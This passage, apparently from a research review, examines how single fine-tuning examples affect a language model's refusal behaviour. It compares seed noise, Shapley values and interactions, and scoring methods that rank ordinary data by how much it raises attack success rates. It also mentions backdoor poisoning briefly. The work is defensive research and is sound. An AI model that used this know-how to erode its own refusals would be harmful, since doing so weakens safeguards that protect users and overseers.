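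When only the composition of the training batches varied, the average p-value was 0.025 for a two-layer network trained on 150 images of digits and 0.786 for a larger vision model trained with LoRA on the same images. So differences in batch composition can hide an example's effect even when the starting weights are fixed. These are image models, but fine-tuning a chat model with LoRA involves the same kind of randomness.

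Their results also show that a score can be more stable than the effect it is meant to estimate. With different starting weights, the average p-value on the digit images was 0.331 for actual leave-one-out effects and 0.003 for the cosine similarity of gradients. On average, none of the gradient scores they examined in detail correlated with the leave-one-out effects. So although a reliable safety value must agree across seeds, that agreement doesn't show that the value is right.

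*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* samples many sets of weights around one trained model. This captures uncertainty near that model, but training with another seed may produce weights much further away.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) points out that an example can change the spread of results without much changing their average. In a small regression problem, removing one example shifted the average prediction most, while removing a different one changed the distribution most, making the predictions much more uncertain. For refusal, an example might leave the average ASR at 13% but widen the range across seeds from 10–16% to 2–40%. Its ordinary safety value would be zero, but a developer who trains and releases a single model would want to know about it.

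*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) defines an example's influence by how easily one could tell from a run's result whether the example was in the training data. When the results follow bell curves, its measure μ is the shift in the average divided by the standard deviation between runs. An effect of 0.7 points with a standard deviation of 8.6 gives a μ of 0.08, which means the example's presence is very hard to detect. To avoid retraining, f-INE compares gradient dot products from batches with and without the example at many steps of one run. On Llama-3.1-8B, its scores varied 64% less across three seeds than those of LESS, a gradient similarity method. That test measured how planted examples changed the model's opinions, not its refusals.

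### Has anyone tested this for refusal?

No published study seems to have measured whether the safety values of individual examples keep their rank or sign across fine-tuning seeds. The closest evidence comes from studies that measured either attribution or refusal, but not both.

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) reports a test of attribution on a small Qwen model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's own replies, taught the model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Models trained with three different seeds and otherwise identical settings did so on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts. Nautiyal checked whether gradient similarity ranked replies containing "QZXBT" above other replies to the same prompt, after correcting for the replies' fluency. The AUROC was 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 for the three seeds, where 0.5 is chance.

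With a new batch of replies, the second model's figure fell from 0.624 to 0.526. The new figure is below the first batch's 95% confidence interval of 0.548 to 0.700, so an interval computed within one run can be much too narrow.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured refusal in 150 one-billion-parameter models. They safety-trained each base model twice on the same examples, changing only the order. The two versions had almost the same weak points. Across 3,212 jailbreak prompts, their non-refusal rates had an average correlation of 0.984, after correcting for the noise from sampling 20 replies per prompt. But example order accounted for 19% of the variation between models in the overall non-refusal rate. A safety value is a difference between such rates, so it can be unstable even when the same prompts remain the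 hardest to refuse.

When the base models came from different pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811. This suggests that safety values measured on one base model could change on another, even one pretrained on the same data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) found a similar limit for influence rankings, with two OLMo 2 models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters sharing only 41.5% of their top-ranked training examples.

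### What a sound report would include

A study of safety values should fine-tune on identical data with several seeds and publish the standard deviation of refusal between those runs, so that readers can do the calculation above. It should also repeat the whole estimate with new seeds and new subsets, and use the spread of the results to give each value a confidence interval. Repeating the test on a second set of harmful prompts would show how much the values depend on the first set.

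Two existing methods estimate uncertainty in Shapley values, though neither was designed to measure noise between fine-tuning seeds. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) gives each participant's Shapley value a mean and a variance, and separates uncertainty about the data from the error of sampling too few orders of adding participants. *DUPRE* (2025) predicts the utilities of untested combinations and puts uncertainty bands around the resulting Shapley values. In a test with five data owners, the bands from its own version of the method always contained the true values.

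The most informative single figure would be the share of examples whose interval excludes zero, so that the sign of their effect is clear. This share needs a correction for the number of examples. If 5,000 examples had no effect, about 250 of their 95% intervals would still exclude zero by chance, so a study of that size that reported 300 such intervals would have found very little.

If the sign of the effect is clear for only a few examples, the developer can measure groups of examples instead. Ten examples that each change ASR by 0.7 points would together change it by 7 points. Measuring that change would take about 24 runs with the group and 24 without, compared with 2,370 of each to measure one example's effect with the same relative precision. This works only if the ten effects are additive.

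## What happens when an example's effect depends on the others?

Two training examples interact when their joint effect on refusal differs from the sum of their separate effects. If examples i and j join a set S that contains neither of them, their interaction is

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

In the worked example, A and B are near-duplicate harmless answers and C is a refusal demonstration. Without C, the interaction of A and B is 55 − 60 − 60 + 90 = +25. Each alone lowers refusal by 30 points, but together they lower it by 35, not the 60 they would if their effects added. With C present, the interaction is 80 − 85 − 85 + 95 = +5.

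The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls an interaction positive when a group's combined influence exceeds the sum of its members' influences. If two examples each lower refusal, a positive interaction means that together they lower it by less than their separate effects added together. Without B, the interaction between A and C is +20, because C raises refusal by 5 points on its own but by 25 once A has lowered it.

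### Where interactions go in a single value

We can write the whole table of refusal rates as the original 90% plus one term for each combination of examples. Each term is the part of a combination's effect that its smaller combinations don't explain:

| Combination | Term |
|---|---|
| A | −30 |
| B | −30 |
| C | +5 |
| A and B | +25 |
| A and C | +20 |
| B and C | +20 |
| A, B and C | −20 |

The terms add up to −10, the change from 90 to 80. A Shapley value gives an example its own term plus an equal share of every joint term that includes it. For A, that is −30 + 25/2 + 20/2 − 20/3 = −14.2. For C, it is 5 + 10 + 10 − 6.7 = +18.3, so nearly three-quarters of C's value depends on A and B being in the dataset. The leave-one-out effect instead gives each example all of every joint term that includes it, so these effects don't add up to the total.

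Neither number shows which joint terms it contains. If the developer later removes A and B, C's value falls from 18.3 to 5, and they could not have predicted that from the original list of values.

### Redundancy

Suppose any one of three interchangeable examples lowers refusal from 90% to 60%, and the others then add nothing. If we write the total effect as a sum of terms for each example and each combination of examples, each single example has a term of −30 points, each pair has +30, and the trio has −30. The single-example terms add up to a fall of 90 points, and including the pairs brings the total to zero. Adding the three-way term gives the correct fall of 30 points. With ten interchangeable examples, the sum needs terms for every combination, up to all ten.

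A product describes the same pattern much more briefly:

v = 60 + 30 × (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)(1 − z₃)

Here zᵢ is 1 if example i is present and 0 otherwise. Heidari and colleagues build datamodels from this idea. Each model is either a sum of a few products or a related chain of small tables, so it can represent interactions among many examples with few parameters.

One test of these datamodels used small transformers that learned to chain three arithmetic steps. The training data came in 24 groups, several of which taught the same step. A linear datamodel fitted to 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible combinations of groups had a normalized squared error of 0.67 on new combinations, where always predicting the average would give about 1. Adding pair terms reduced the error to 0.35, and the best product-based model reached 0.07. When every group that taught one of the required steps was removed,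 the linear model's typical error in predicting the result was about twice that of the best product-based model. A datamodel with three-way terms did worse than the linear one, so including more interactions doesn't guarantee better predictions.

Heidari and colleagues designed that task to contain redundancy. The gains were smaller on their more ordinary fine-tuning tasks. On the sport and music task, the product-based model beat the linear datamodel, but a datamodel with only pair terms did not. For news classification, the best product-based model reduced the median error in Shapley values only from 36% to 33%.

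Refusal may be closer to the redundant case, since fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples can weaken it as much as fine-tuning on 5,000. A developer who finds only near-zero leave-one-out effects should therefore try removing whole clusters of similar examples.

### Refusal demonstrations that offset damage

Guo and colleagues found that safety examples and Alpaca examples can offset each other. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 256 safety examples, which reduced its attack success rate (ASR) to 0%. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it to 85.7%, higher than the 75.4% for the model without the extra safety training. When they started with about 10,000 safety examples, the ASR after Alpaca fine-tuning was still 59.6%. But when the safety examples came after the Alpaca examples, ten were enough to return ASR to 0% after 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough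 after 5,000.

After the damage, the ten examples were therefore worth up to 8.6 points each, and an estimate from the undamaged model would miss nearly all of that effect.

Guo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests mostly intact and disrupts the last step, which turns recognition into a refusal. Starting each reply with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", with no further training, reduced ASR from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256 safety examples. Copying the final layer's activations from a safe model into its damaged version restored 96.9% of the refusal margin. If they are right, a few demonstrations can repair refusal on many kinds of request, and additional ones soon become redundant. However, they tested the repaired models for knowledge and reasoning, not over-refusal, so the ten examples may have restored the model's judgment or only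 taught it to refuse more often.

### Thresholds

Refusal can also hold for a while and then collapse. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain how this could happen even if training follows a smooth path. They assume that safety depends heavily on a few directions in weight space. Ordinary fine-tuning at first moves the weights almost at right angles to those directions, so refusal barely changes. But the gradient changes direction as the weights move, which bends the path toward the sensitive directions.

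The distance moved in those directions then grows with the square of training time, as it does for an object under constant acceleration. The loss of safety grows with the square of that distance, so it grows at least in proportion to

λγ²t⁴

where t is training time, λ measures how sharply safety falls in the sensitive directions and γ measures how strongly the path bends toward them. If the loss follows this formula, doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. Halfway through a run, only about 6% of the final loss has occurred.

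When examples interact, their leave-one-out effects can add up to much more or much less than the total damage to refusal. Suppose that 100 interchangeable examples cause damage in proportion to the fourth power of their number. Each has a Shapley value of 1% of the total, but removing one reduces the damage by 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, so the leave-one-out effects would add up to almost four times the actual damage. Once refusal has collapsed and the damage has leveled off, the same examples would have leave-one-out effects near zero.

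The theory applies only to early training, and it measures safety by the probabilities of ideal replies, not by the number of refusals. In their experiments, Springer and colleagues test whether there are few sensitive directions and whether movement along them distinguishes dangerous datasets from safe ones. They don't test the fourth-power growth itself.

Existing measurements of refusal are too coarse to test it either. The smallest Alpaca set that Guo and colleagues used had 100 examples, and with full fine-tuning the collapse was already complete at that size, after only 25 weight updates (five passes in batches of 20). Their LoRA results look more like a delayed collapse. ASR for the original Llama model fell slightly after 100 examples but was 44.8% after 5,000. So the average Alpaca example appears slightly protective in the small dataset and harmful in the large one.

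For openly harmful data, the number of examples may matter more than their share of the dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports this for backdoors, in which a model learns to comply with harmful requests that contain a hidden trigger. If the finding also holds without a trigger, adding harmless data won't reduce the damage, and a harmful example's effect will depend mainly on how many other harmful examples are present.

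### Order within a run

The function v(S) depends only on which examples are in S, not on their order in training. Results from Guo and colleagues suggest that order can matter a great deal, since ten safety examples at the end did more than 256 at the beginning. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 refusal examples into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the harmfulness rate fell by only about 10 points. These comparisons are loose because the models differ and because Guo and colleagues used a lower learning rate for the initial safety training than for the Alpaca examples.

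The theory from Springer and colleagues is one reason to expect order effects. If the gradient gradually turns toward the sensitive directions, the same harmless example does more damage late in training than early.

A developer who shuffles the data can average over several seeds to get an example's value at a typical position. But if the real run will put the refusal demonstrations last, the valuation runs should do the same. Otherwise, the demonstrations will probably look less useful than they are.

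### When almost any example does damage

Individual values would be most useful if a few bad examples caused most of the loss. Guo and colleagues tested this by choosing the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety. Method 1 picked those whose gradients least resembled the gradient from openly harmful examples, and method 2 used another published selection procedure. The table shows ASR after full fine-tuning:

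| Llama model before Alpaca | 100 random examples | Least conflict, method 1 | Least conflict, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing examples with less conflict lowered ASR in five of the six comparisons, by as much as 28.8 points. In the sixth, ASR rose by 7.2 points. Each condition's ASR is an average over only two seeds. If training noise is 8.6 points, as in the earlier calculations, the difference between two conditions also has a standard error of 8.6 points. The largest reduction is then hard to attribute to chance, but the increase could easily be noise.

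No selection prevented the collapse. In the model with 256 safety examples, random data raised ASR by an average of 0.83 points per example, and the selected data raised it by 0.54. Guo and colleagues conclude that generic drift, the change in weights that almost any fine-tuning causes, is enough to disrupt refusal. Their scores may have missed some of the conflict, so the unavoidable damage from fine-tuning on Alpaca examples may be less than 0.54 points per example.

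The balance between drift and selection seems to vary with the model. Selection caused most of the damage when Springer and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A judge scored the model's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the score rose from 1.11 to 1.76 with 100 random Alpaca examples and to 3.70 with 100 that gradient matching had identified as dangerous.

When drift dominates, an example's value combines the damage that any replacement would also do with the damage specific to that example. Replacing an example valued at −0.83 with one valued at −0.80 would gain almost nothing, even if the first looks harmful on its own. The difference between two examples' values is therefore more useful for choosing data than either value alone. The shared damage is a reason to change the training recipe rather than the data. In the model with 256 safety examples, ASR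 after training on 100 Alpaca examples was 24.5% with LoRA, down from 85.7% without it, with no data selection.

### Why the best k examples need not form the best set

Suppose D and E are nearly identical demonstrations of refusing fraud requests. Either one raises refusal by 20 points, and having both adds nothing more. F demonstrates refusing a malware request and always adds 8 points. The Shapley values of D, E and F are 10, 10 and 8, so a developer who keeps the two highest-valued examples, D and E, gains 20 points. Keeping D and F would gain 28.

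In *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. If the utility function can be anything, no rule that uses only the examples' Shapley values to choose the higher-utility of two datasets has a better worst-case guarantee than a coin toss. A dataset of n examples has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty subsets but only n Shapley values, so very different utility functions can produce identical values. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* gives a family of three-example cases in which every Shapley value is zero, yet the utilities of the three pairs can be any numbers.

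The theorem covers many utilities that no real training process would produce. Wang and colleagues also identify cases in which choosing the top k is optimal. One is a dataset with k good examples and some bad ones, where replacing a bad example with a good one never lowers utility. Another is any utility of the form

v(S) = f(w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ), summing over the examples i in S

where f never decreases. This second case allows thresholds. If each example pushes some hidden quantity up or down by a fixed amount, and refusal collapses when the total falls too low, an additive prediction of refusal will be wrong but the ranking will still select the best set. Redundancy and offsetting can break this form. In the worked example, B and C together lower refusal from 90 to 85, so B's push must be stronger than C's. But adding both to A raises refusal from 60 to 80, so C's push must be stronger than B's.

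Their experiments with simple classifiers are consistent with this. On clean datasets, the top examples by Shapley value did about as well as random ones, sometimes slightly worse. When many labels were wrong, the top examples matched or beat the best random subset. By analogy, Shapley values should be more useful for separating harmful examples from ordinary ones than for choosing among ordinary ones.

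### Selecting for each prompt separately

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* proposes a remedy called NASH. It computes each example's Shapley value separately for every test item, which needs no extra training runs. It then builds the set one example at a time, each time choosing the example that most increases

Σ −exp(−λ × total value for the item), summing over the test items

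The total value for a test item is the sum of the chosen examples' Shapley values for it, and λ controls how quickly the benefit of further examples shrinks. In the example with D, E and F, we can treat fraud and malware as two test items. With λ = 0.1, NASH first chooses D. Adding E would then raise the objective by 0.23, because fraud is already partly covered, while adding F would raise it by 0.55. NASH therefore chooses F and finds the best pair.

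The paper shows that a single value for each training example can hide how its effect varies across test items. Two examples in one dataset had the same overall Shapley value, but their values for individual test items had a correlation of only 0.18. In the paper's main comparisons, including those with language models, NASH selection gave higher accuracy than both random selection and ordinary Shapley selection at every dataset size. Once the Shapley values were available, NASH took about 53 seconds to choose 10,000 of 20,000 examples for 5,000 test items.

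One difficulty in applying NASH to refusal is that its step-by-step selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible objective only if no Shapley value is negative. With negative values, an example's benefit may grow instead of shrinking as the set gets larger. The paper measures this with a ratio that should be close to 1. On one dataset, the ratio was −6.28 with all the examples and 0.85 after removing the lowest-valued fifth. Removing a fifth is reasonable when a minority of labels are wrong, but if most ordinary examples lower refusal, removing those with negative values may leave little data. NASH might still work well, but no one seems to have tested it on refusal.

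### Measuring interactions directly

An interaction index averages the interaction of two examples over many possible sets of other examples. The Shapley interaction index uses weights like those of the Shapley value. For A and B, it gives equal weight to their interaction without C (25) and with C (5), so the index is (25 + 5)/2 = 15. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) proposes averaging over random orders of the examples, measuring the interaction each time in the set of examples that come before both members of the pair. C comes before both A and B in a third of the orders, which gives (2/3) × 25 + (1/3) × 5 = 18.3. The Shapley–Taylor indices for all the pairs and the effects of each example on its own add up to the total change in refusal, −10.

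Computing these indices for individual examples would take an extremely large number of training runs. A dataset of 10,000 examples has about 50 million pairs, and measuring each pair's interaction means comparing four datasets instead of two, which adds noise. With training noise of 8.6 points, measuring one interaction in one context with a standard error of 0.25 points would take about 19,000 runs, four times as many as measuring one example's effect.

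Groups of examples are much more practical. Ten groups have 45 pairs, and the 1,023 runs needed for exact Shapley values are also enough to calculate every interaction, apart from noise. Product-based datamodels could reduce the number of runs. Heidari and colleagues tested one with eight groups and a simple statistical model, fitting it to 64 of the 256 combinations. On average, it estimated Shapley values, pair interactions and three-way interactions more accurately than the other datamodels they compared.

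### The influence of a group

Influence functions avoid retraining, but the usual estimate for a group is the sum of its members' influences, which assumes the examples don't interact. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) points out that removing a group can change the model's weights too much for this approximation to hold.

For example, the average of five ones and five zeros is 0.5, and removing the five ones lowers it to 0. An influence function predicts that removing each one lowers the average by 0.05, or 0.25 in total, which is half the true change. The estimate doesn't account for the growing weight of each remaining number as the ones are removed. A second-order term partly corrects for this and raises the predicted drop to 0.375.

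Basu and colleagues found that, for linear models, their second-order version matched actual retraining more closely across groups of different sizes and types. For a large language model, the correction would be harder to compute because it also needs the curvature that the group contributes to the training loss. That curvature differs for every group, so a developer can't compute one score per example and add up the scores. If the developer already suspects a particular group, retraining without that group is simpler and accounts for every interaction between its members.

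## How well do similarity scores rank ordinary examples by the damage they do?

Similarity scores can pick out small sets of ordinary-looking examples that badly weaken refusal, but most of them rank the rest of a dataset poorly. Each score measures how closely the model's representation of a training example resembles its representations of harmful answers, on the assumption that closer examples do more damage. Scoring doesn't require retraining the model on different subsets, so most of these methods take far less compute than Shapley values or datamodels.

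### From a hidden state to a ranking

As a language model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, turned hidden states into a ranking in four steps:

1. Run the model on ten harmful questions with harmful answers, and save the final layer's hidden state at the last token of each answer. These ten hidden states are the target set.
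2. Save the same hidden state for every training example.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between each example and each target, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths.
4. Select the examples that are most similar to the targets.

If an example's hidden state is (3, 4) and the target is (4, 3), their dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles.

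This representation similarity describes the text of an example, not what training on it would do to the weights. He and colleagues therefore also tried gradients, using two target sets: ten harmful answers, and refusals of the same ten questions. If gᵢ is an example's gradient scaled to length 1, its score is

gᵢ · g_harmful − gᵢ · g_refusing

where the other two terms are the average gradients of the target sets. This is close to TracIn, but it uses only the original model.

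### The 100 highest-scoring examples

To test both scores, He and colleagues removed openly harmful examples from Alpaca and Dolly, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 selected examples at a time, and had a judge model rate the replies to 520 harmful requests. The original model's attack success rate (ASR) was 0%. The table gives the average ASR over five runs, with the standard deviation in parentheses:

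| Selection | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 13.0% (8.6) | 8.2% (5.0) |
| Representation similarity | 71.0% (2.0) | 31.8% (6.0) |
| Gradients, two target sets | 66.5% (5.5) | 53.3% (17.4) |

Training noise can't explain the gap between selected and random examples. The random rows used a new selection for each run, so their spread also includes differences between selections. The 8.6 points used earlier as the estimate of training noise may therefore be somewhat too high, although the standard deviation for fixed selections ranged from about 1 to about 20 points.

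On Dolly, the gradient score did better than representation similarity by about 2.6 standard errors. That advantage depended on the model. When He and colleagues fine-tuned the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat on the same two Dolly selections, the attack success rate was 64.3% for the gradient selection and 63.1% for the representation-similarity selection.

On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, representation similarity ranked the examples backward. Fine-tuning on the 100 most similar examples led to an ASR of 18.3%, compared with 47.3% for the 100 least similar. The gradient score ranked them correctly, with 53.4% for the top 100 and 19.4% for the bottom 100.

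Representation similarity may owe much of its success on Alpaca to selecting lists, a format that is rare in GSM8K. Its top Alpaca examples were all lists or bullet points, and lists do more damage than the average Alpaca example. Fine-tuning on 100 random list examples led to an ASR of 39.4%.

### Why a harmful target set is not enough

With only the harmful target set, the gradient score failed at the bottom of the ranking, and on Dolly at the top as well:

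| Target sets | Alpaca, top 100 | Alpaca, bottom 100 | Dolly, top 100 | Dolly, bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 46.6% | 53.1% | 4.9% | 47.9% |
| Harmful and refusing | 66.5% | 3.8% | 53.3% | 17.5% |

He and colleagues only speculate that the one-sided score misses some confounding factor. One candidate is the part of the gradient that a harmful answer shares with a refusal of the same question, since both concern the same topic. Take two invented examples:

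| Training example | Dot product with harmful answers | Dot product with refusals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +3 | +4 | −1 |
| Y | −3 | −6 | +3 |

Training on X makes harmful answers more likely, but it raises the likelihood of refusals by more. Training on Y makes both less likely, but it lowers the likelihood of refusals by more. The one-sided score counts only the effect on harmful answers, so it ranks X at the top and Y at the bottom, even though Y is the example that pushes the model toward complying. Subtracting the score for refusals removes the change common to both kinds of answer and ranks Y above X.

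The choice of harmful targets still matters. The top 100 Alpaca examples reached the 66.5% in the table with targets about illegal activities, but only 40.2% with targets about hate speech. In a separate comparison, cutting the harmful set from ten examples to five lowered the figure for the top 100 from 54.8% to 17.1%.

### Choosing a layer and a direction

Later methods returned to hidden states, which take less computation than gradients, but took them from a layer that seems to control refusal. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (LARF; Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds this layer by strengthening and weakening the weights of one layer at a time by 10% or 20%, then counting refusals on 110 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill time". The layer whose scaling changes the count most is called the safety-sensitive layer. LARF then scores each training example by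 its cosine similarity to the average harmful answer at that layer, minus its similarity to the average refusal. As with gradients, using only the harmful set made both ends of the ranking worse.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, replace the two similarities with a single direction. They average the hidden states of 100 harmful answers, subtract the average for 100 refusals of the same questions, and call the result the compliance direction, v. They pick the layer where v best separates the two groups. In the three models that both teams studied, this gave layers 14, 14 and 19, next to LARF's 13, 13 and 18. An example's score is

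(h_training − h_own) · v

Here h_training is the average hidden state over the answer in the dataset, and h_own is the average over the answer the model would have given anyway. Subtracting h_own makes sense because training a model on something it already does should change little. However, generating an answer for every example is slow, so Zhang and colleagues replace h_own with the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

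The paper supports this shortcut with a correlation above 0.9 between a dataset's average score and how compliant GPT-4 judged its answers to be. The datasets consisted of acceptances or refusals, so the correlation mainly shows that the score distinguishes between the two. Ranking Alpaca examples is harder because nearly all of their answers are acceptances. *DataShield* (2026), a different paper with the same short title, scores examples against safety directions shared by three models.

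Both teams tested their rankings by fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring and the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. These are the ASR figures from Zhang and colleagues for Llama 3 8B and Dolly, on a benchmark of direct harmful requests called DirectHarm4:

| Ranking method | Top 1,000 | Bottom 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard's probability that the example is unsafe | 82.5% | 66.8% |
| Gradients, two target sets | 79.3% | 55.5% |
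| LARF | 81.5% | 9.5% |
| Compliance direction | 91.0% | 2.0% |

Fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples raised the model's score from 12.8% to 37.0%. At the top of the ranking, the methods differ little, and a content filter does about as well as LARF, so an example's text helps identify the most damaging ones. One of the top-ranked Dolly examples explains how to fool a parent with a fake fever, which a content filter could plausibly catch. At the bottom of the ranking, only LARF and the compliance direction found examples that were safe to train on.

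The comparison between methods is less certain than it appears in the table, because Li and colleagues ran many of the same tests and got different results. For Llama 3 fine-tuned on the bottom 1,000 Alpaca examples by two-sided gradients, they report an ASR of 4.3%, while Zhang and colleagues report 30.0%. For random Dolly examples, Li and colleagues report 55.3% and Zhang and colleagues report 37.0%. LARF's results were much more consistent, at 79.3% and 81.5% for the top 1,000 Dolly examples.

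### What a projection leaves out

Scores like the compliance projection look quite different from influence functions, but Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, show that they are related. Concept Influence takes the influence function formula but replaces the target reply with a direction v in the hidden states, which could stand for compliance. It estimates how an example changes the model's activation along v:

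g_vᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

The gradient g_v shows how the activation along v on a test prompt would respond to each weight. H⁻¹ is the inverse Hessian, as before. Kowal and colleagues then simplify the formula in stages:

1. Replacing H⁻¹ with the identity matrix removes the curvature correction.
2. What remains includes a matrix that describes how a weight change caused by the training text affects the hidden state for the test prompt. Replacing that matrix with the identity too treats any push on the training text as an equal push on the test prompt.
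3. Approximating the remaining gradient by the difference between the training answer's hidden state and that of the model's own answer gives the projection in the formula above.
4. Dropping the model's own answer leaves a plain dot product between v and the example's hidden state.

Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the inverse Hessian. The projection in step 3 took 142 seconds to score the same number, and the dot product in step 4 took 57 seconds.

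The second simplification is the risky one for refusal, because a cooking answer weakens refusal of malware requests only if a weight change learned on one kind of text affects a very different kind. Kowal and colleagues tested the traits "evil" and sycophancy, but not refusal. Projections worked well when the training data were close in subject to the test questions and were less reliable when the data were distant. For math solutions containing mistakes, the plain dot product sometimes failed altogether.

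### Scoring the drift of the weights

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work with weights instead of hidden states. They fine-tune the aligned model on unsafe answers and call the total change in its weights the danger direction. Training the aligned model to prefer safe answers gives a safety direction. They then fine-tune the aligned model on ordinary data and measure how far its weights move along each direction.

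In three models trained on Alpaca or Dolly, the weights moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. Refusal fell at a different pace. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, most of the movement came early, while a reward model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 even though the movement had slowed. This resembles the delayed collapse that Springer and colleagues predict.

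Moving the weights directly along the danger direction also made all three models less safe, so the direction does affect safety. But it may also capture effects of training that are unrelated to danger. The unsafe and ordinary runs both train a model to imitate answers, whereas the safety direction comes from preference training, so some of the steady movement could come from imitation training in general. A direction learned from harmless answers would have been a useful control.

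The SQSD score (for "Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation") applies this idea to single examples. For each weight matrix m that LoRA adjusts, it computes the change uₘ from one training step on the example, scaled to length 1. With dₘ and sₘ as the danger and safety directions, also scaled to length 1, the score is

Σₘ (uₘ · dₘ − uₘ · sₘ)

This is another two-sided gradient score. The main difference is that its targets are the results of two complete training runs, not the average gradients of ten answers. It takes more compute than it appears to, because it needs those runs and a trial fine-tuning run on ordinary data. The trial run produces a partly trained model whose safety responds strongly to movement along the danger direction. With a less sensitive starting point, the gap in ASR between the highest- and lowest-scoring examples shrank from 68.7 to 37.3 points.

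### Testing the whole ranking

A developer who wants a safety value for every example needs the middle of the ranking to be right too. Wang and colleagues split 5,000 examples into five slices of 1,000, from highest to lowest predicted risk, and fine-tuned a separate model on each slice. If a ranking is right, ASR should fall from each slice to the next. These are their results for Qwen3-8B on Dolly:

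| Ranking method | Slice 1 (highest risk) | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 | Slice 5 (lowest risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 9.6% | 16.4% | 52.2% | 27.6% | 25.6% |
| Gradients, two target sets | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |
| LARF | 84.2% | 70.9% | 12.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% |
| Reward model | 59.8% | 14.9% | 4.6% | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| SQSD | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

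The reward model scores the safety of each training answer as written, so it serves as a content filter. The SQSD row uses a danger direction from BeaverTails, a collection that includes unsafe answers. Wang and colleagues also tested a direction from a second collection, Aegis, which makes 12 SQSD settings across three models and two datasets. Each of the other methods has six:

| Ranking method | Slice 1 minus slice 5, average | Settings with a steady fall |
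|---|---|---|
| SQSD | 49.9 points | 10 of 12 |
| Reward model | 43.8 points | 1 of 6 |
| LARF | 33.8 points | 0 of 6 |
| Gradients, two target sets | 6.7 points | 1 of 6 |
| Representation similarity | 0.6 points | 0 of 6 |

A random ranking would produce a steady fall only once in 120 tries, so SQSD's record isn't luck. But a steady fall is a harsh test for the other methods, because Wang and colleagues report no repeat runs or standard deviations, and each measurement appears to come from a single fine-tuning run. If neighboring slices truly differed by 10 points and each measurement had a typical error of 8.6 points, even a perfect ranking would show a steady fall less than 40% of the time. LARF failed this test on Qwen3-8B and Dolly only because slice 4 was 6 points above slice 3, although its gap of 83 points between slices 1 and 5 was larger than SQSD's 69.

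The average gap is a fairer measure, and SQSD leads the reward model by only 6 points on it. LARF did well on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen3-8B with Dolly, but it failed on Llama-2-7B-Chat, with gaps of −0.4 and −1.6 points. The search for LARF's safety-sensitive layer started at layer 11 and selected that same layer for Llama-2-7B-Chat, so a better layer may lie outside the range searched.

Wang and colleagues also sometimes changed SQSD's starting checkpoint. They normally used the one where safety was most sensitive, but switched to a lower-ranked one in some settings where the first gave scores that didn't predict the damage consistently. They list three such settings, all among the ten successes. Without those three, SQSD still succeeded in seven of nine settings. A developer using SQSD on new data couldn't tell whether to switch checkpoints without first fine-tuning on the slices.

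The result also depends somewhat on the test prompts. When Wang and colleagues gave the same fine-tuned models two other sets of harmful requests, ASR fell steadily in nine of the 12 SQSD settings on each set. One model, trained on a middle slice of Alpaca, had an ASR of 18.7% on the main benchmark and 76.0% on another.

### Answer length

Raw gradient scores are biased toward short answers. An example's loss is averaged over the tokens of its answer, and the first token is usually hard to predict. The end of a very short answer is also hard to predict, because the model was trained mostly on longer ones. If those two positions each have a loss of 6 and every other token has a loss of 1, the average is 3.5 for a four-token answer and 1.1 for a 100-token answer. A larger loss tends to produce a larger gradient, and so a larger dot product with any target the gradient resembles.

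Wang and colleagues tested SQSD without scaling the updates to length 1. The top slice of Dolly then had answers averaging 12 tokens and an ASR of only 13.1%, compared with 41.3% for the middle slice. When the researchers ranked Dolly by answer length alone, the slice with the shortest answers, averaging three tokens, had the lowest ASR, at 1.8%, so very short answers are not especially dangerous.

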